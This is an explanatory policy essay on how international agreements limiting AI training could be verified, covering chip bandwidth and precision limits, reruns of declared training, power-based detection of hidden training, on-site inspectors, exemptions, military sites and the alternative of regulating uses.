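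The amount of a resource that matters also changes much faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used 8 kilograms as its "significant quantity" for decades. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so a treaty's significant quantity of chips would have to fall too. Quantity matters little for a model's weights, because anyone with one copy can make more, and a thief can copy the file while leaving the original in place.

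Chips also have far more legitimate users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips with fissile material and chemical precursors. The comparison suits the paper's aim of keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, because for that a government mainly needs to know where the chips are and who has them. It fits less well when the suspect is a lawful owner with 100,000 registered chips, since the government already has that information and needs to know how the chips are being used.

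### Limiting what chips can do

One approach is to set up a cluster so that it can run models but can't easily train large ones. Developers usually split training among many groups of chips. Each group works out how every weight should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. A group that only runs a finished model needs to send much less, because its output is text.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Suppose each group has 128 H100s and an outside connection of 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home internet line. If the group runs a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at a tenth of its top speed, it writes about 171,000 tokens a second. At four bytes each, that takes up about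 5 percent of the connection. To train the same model together with other groups, it would have to send an adjustment for each of 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, this would take

(671 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) / 10⁸ bits per second ≈ 107,000 seconds,

or about 30 hours, and a normal training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times.

A bandwidth limit doesn't restrict training inside a single group of chips. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s would take 91 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and only 9 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Smaller groups would be safer, but the largest models might not fit in their memory. Better methods for training over slow connections would also weaken the limit, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on them. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing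 equipment, and that inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. This makes it one of the more practical ideas, at least for text.

Regulators could also limit how fast chips do arithmetic. To write one token, a chip has to read all of the model's active weights from memory, but it performs only about two operations on each. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so with 8-bit weights and one user it performs about 6.7 trillion operations per second, less than 1 percent of its top speed. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic speed could serve that user just as quickly but would take about ten times as long to train a model.

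In practice, companies serve many users at once so that each reading of the weights produces many tokens, which takes more arithmetic per reading. A limit on arithmetic speed would therefore make AI services more expensive. It would also slow training without preventing it, so someone with enough chips could make up the difference. NVIDIA's H20, which it designed for China, already has something like this limit, with about 15 percent of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers but faster memory.

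Limits on numerical precision help separate AI from other computing. AI mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, whereas many simulations of weather or weapons need 64-bit ones. Chips that were slow at low precision could still run these simulations but would be poor at AI. Such limits would not separate training from inference, since both use low precision, and they would hinder scientists who combine simulations with AI.

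No treaty uses any of these limits as a check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or delay, but only two, both by MIRI researchers, include limits on speed or precision.

### Declaring work and rerunning it

Inspectors could instead let chips run normally and ask the operator to declare what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared work is genuine and complies with the rules, and checking that the operator hasn't left anything out.

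To check the declared work, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training on its own chips, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the operator has misreported a fraction f of the intervals and the verifier reruns n of them, the chance of catching at least one false report is about

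1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the intervals are misreported, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. A rerun won't match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so the verifier has to allow for small differences.

Rerunning work shows that a declaration is true, but it can't reveal work that the operator never declared. It also requires a datacenter that both sides trust with a developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The basic technique is familiar because developers repeat each other's experiments all the time, but nobody has yet shown that it works between rival governments.

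The verifier can look for undeclared work by comparing a site's capacity with the operator's declared work, much as the IAEA does with plutonium. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, too little is left for a banned training run. The table shows how accurate these accounts would have to be, assuming the same training speed as before.

| H100s at the site | Maximum training in 30 days | Share needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run |
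|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 39% |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.39% |

Compute use is hardest to account for at the largest sites, even though they are the easiest to find. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1 percent accounting error could hide two banned runs a month. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error there would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities". The agency compensates with cameras and other checks, and AI inspectors would have to do the same.

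### Measuring power from outside

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so a sensor on the supply cable might tell them apart without access to the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested this on an NVIDIA H200 chip with seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs. The method could separate training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings, even for previously unseen models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report. This is cheaper, but the verifier has to trust data from a machine that the operator controls.

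These classifiers learn from examples of training, and they do worse against some kinds of disguised training that were not among the examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing only its declared work and flagged anything that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But without a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, it can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

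Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips showing the same pattern at once, as chips in a large training run would. But nobody has shown how well this works in a real datacenter.

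*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) predicts that inspectors will rarely get a sensor on every chip, and considers measuring the whole building's power use instead. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The study relies on a simulated datacenter and meter. Even a perfect meter can't show what a computation contains, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out.

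### Approved techniques and inspectors

Under MIRI's agreement, developers planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They could agree to small changes in advance, examine copies of the model during training, and have the technical body pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

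This check reveals more about a training run's purpose than a power meter could, because inspectors see the code and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a similar review of training code for new methods, and of the data. But a developer using only approved techniques may still get a much better model by combining them well or choosing better data. Inspectors would also need to understand the code about as well as the people who wrote it. Companies review code every day, but no government has drawn up a list of approved techniques, and it would need constant revision.

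Inspectors could start work before any of the new technology is ready. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. In a datacenter, inspectors could count chips, check seals and confirm that a cluster is switched off. They couldn't see what a running chip was calculating, so they would also need sensors, declarations or staff willing to talk. Interviews and whistleblower protections are also nearly ready, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

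Export officials may develop some of these methods first. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same methods could help monitor a future AI agreement.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until much more research and testing is done. They recommend several independent kinds of check, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. If doubt remains about how chips are being used, the most reliable response for now is to turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a dependable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. They deliberately leave out legal and commercial difficulties, which would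 be the main problem for a hospital that relied on the building's chips.

### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of these checks assume that training and inference are separate activities. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and it makes those attempts by inference. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the model writes k attempts for every one it learns from, inference makes up

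2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3)

of the total operations. With one attempt it is 25 percent, and with nine it is 75 percent. Inference takes up an even larger share of the chips' time, because chips usually write text less efficiently than they train. If they write at a tenth of their top speed and train at half of it, nine attempts for each one used would keep the chips busy with inference 94 percent of the time.

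Much of a reinforcement learning run therefore looks like heavy ordinary use. MIRI's agreement counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definitions don't make clear whether the inference that generates the training text counts toward the limits. The agreement could include that inference, but inspectors would then have to find out which text a model later learned from.

Inspectors could partly solve this problem by checking whether a model's weights have changed, because ordinary use doesn't change them. An operator could give inspectors a fingerprint of each deployed model, a short code calculated from the whole file that would almost certainly change if any weight did. If the fingerprint is the same a month later, nobody has trained that copy. Inspectors would still have to make sure there were no other copies, so the fingerprint works best alongside compute accounts.

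### Judging what a model is used for

Detecting a new training run is easier than judging how people use an existing model. A large training run occupies many chips for days or weeks and produces a new set of weights. A question about hospital schedules and a question about better training methods go through the same model on the same chips and differ only in content, so a person or software has to read them to tell them apart.

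*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests running classifiers on all model inputs and outputs. AI companies already do this to detect people who want help with biological weapons. But rare violations are hard to pick out even with a good classifier. Suppose a company receives a billion requests a day, and one in 100,000 is part of forbidden AI research. A classifier that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would find 9,900 violations and raise about a million false alarms. Inspectors would have to examine around a hundred permitted requests, some of them about people's health or legal problems, for each forbidden one.

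People might disagree about which requests to a deployed model were for a prohibited use. A request to make a program use less memory could come from a phone company or from someone building a larger language model. The purpose may become clear only from a long series of requests, and a user may not have decided on it at the start.

Scale is less useful here too. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users, but they acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even at a small scale. Monitoring inference also works only if inspectors know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely guarded datacenters, which isn't possible for a model whose weights have already been released openly.

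The newer evidence on automated AI research makes this problem harder to ignore. But a limit on research inside the largest AI companies would be easier to check than a rule for every user, because auditors would have far fewer people and projects to watch.

### Exemptions for medicine, vehicles and science

MIRI's agreement would let its technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the body considers safe. The body could presume that such projects deserve approval if they fall below 10²⁴ FLOP.

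Many medical models wouldn't need an exemption. Training a billion-parameter model to read X-rays on the equivalent of 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the monitoring threshold. Some larger scientific models would need one. EvolutionaryScale used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024. A new protein model trained with that much compute would need an exemption, although it could not hold a conversation or run a laboratory.

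An exemption based only on a project's name would be easy to abuse. Regulators could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and ask whether the types and quantities of resources fit the stated purpose. If a hospital group wanted 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its X-ray model and planned to train it on trillions of words of mathematical text and code, inspectors could reasonably refuse the exemption.

But a drug company might legitimately want a general model, because one that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments could be more useful than one that only predicts protein shapes. Some developers of self-driving cars also build on language models, for similar reasons. In these cases the permitted purpose calls for the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent. The technical body could test the model during training and end the exemption if it became too capable outside its field. This would protect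 narrow tools fairly well, but patients would have to wait for any treatment that only a more general model could discover.

### Military and confidential sites

MIRI's agreement wouldn't ban military AI outright. An army could keep using an existing model to plan supply routes, but it would have to show that its chips weren't training a new one. Because few armies want foreign inspectors near their computers, the agreement would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Under the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, inspectors should see only the information they need, to protect military secrets and users' data.

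Older treaties contain compromises of this kind. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that faces a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain factories, but not enter the factories. Inspectors could similarly measure a datacenter's power, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and colleagues think this would provide some clues but not enough assurance.

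A limit on precision might suit some sites better. A laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons with 64-bit numbers could accept chips that are slow at AI, and nobody would have to see its code. This wouldn't work for an intelligence agency that uses language models to translate intercepted calls. The agency might prefer confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run a program they have both reviewed without showing each other their data. The UN board warns that confidential computing probably isn't secure against every government.

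The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection system also has an exception that AI negotiators should not copy. A country may remove nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines, because propulsion is a military but non-explosive use. Australia's planned nuclear submarines could make it one of the first countries to use this provision. An equivalent exception for AI would let a government move 10,000 chips to a military base and train any model there without inspection. Using different verification methods at different sites is easier to defend, although Scher and colleagues concede that countries might reject the agreement if they thought this was unfair.

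### Regulating harmful uses instead

Because permitted and prohibited computing are hard to tell apart, some people would regulate the uses of chips and models rather than the chips and models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued for this in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Governments regulate those products, not motors in general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in part that it didn't consider whether a system would be used in high-risk settings.

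Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a stronger version of the argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether a model's output is harmful depends largely on context that the model and its developer lack. The same persuasive email could be advertising or part of a fraud. They would put more of the defenses where the harm occurs, for example in email filters. The difficulty of judging how people use a model supports this approach, since a bank investigating a fraud knows much more about it than a treaty inspector reading a billion requests.

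Rules on use can also rely on existing institutions. Medical regulators know how to test a diagnostic tool, and courts already punish fraud. Hospitals and programmers with no interest in superintelligence would be free to use any chip or model. For most harms from AI, regulating use is probably the better approach.

Regulating applications is less suited to superintelligence because, like a ban on only the finished system, it may apply too late. A company can run thousands of copies of a model to design its successor without committing fraud or injuring a patient. Ng's comparison also depends on people deciding what to do with the motor, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that it would act on its own.

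Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise because they expect AI to spread slowly, like other important technologies, and think people can keep control through ordinary safeguards on how they deploy it. If they are right, restrictions on training would be very burdensome and prevent little harm. The disagreement is mostly about whether a system could become uncontrollable before anyone deploys it widely, which evidence about existing products can't settle.

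The two sides are closer on chips than their slogans suggest. MIRI's agreement would let people own chips and use them for almost anything except training large general-purpose models, which is a rule about use. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans developing chemical weapons as well as releasing them, but lets factories use the same chemicals to make ink. A supporter of use-based regulation could accept a similar ban on training a superintelligence, but would then need a way to check what large clusters are used for.
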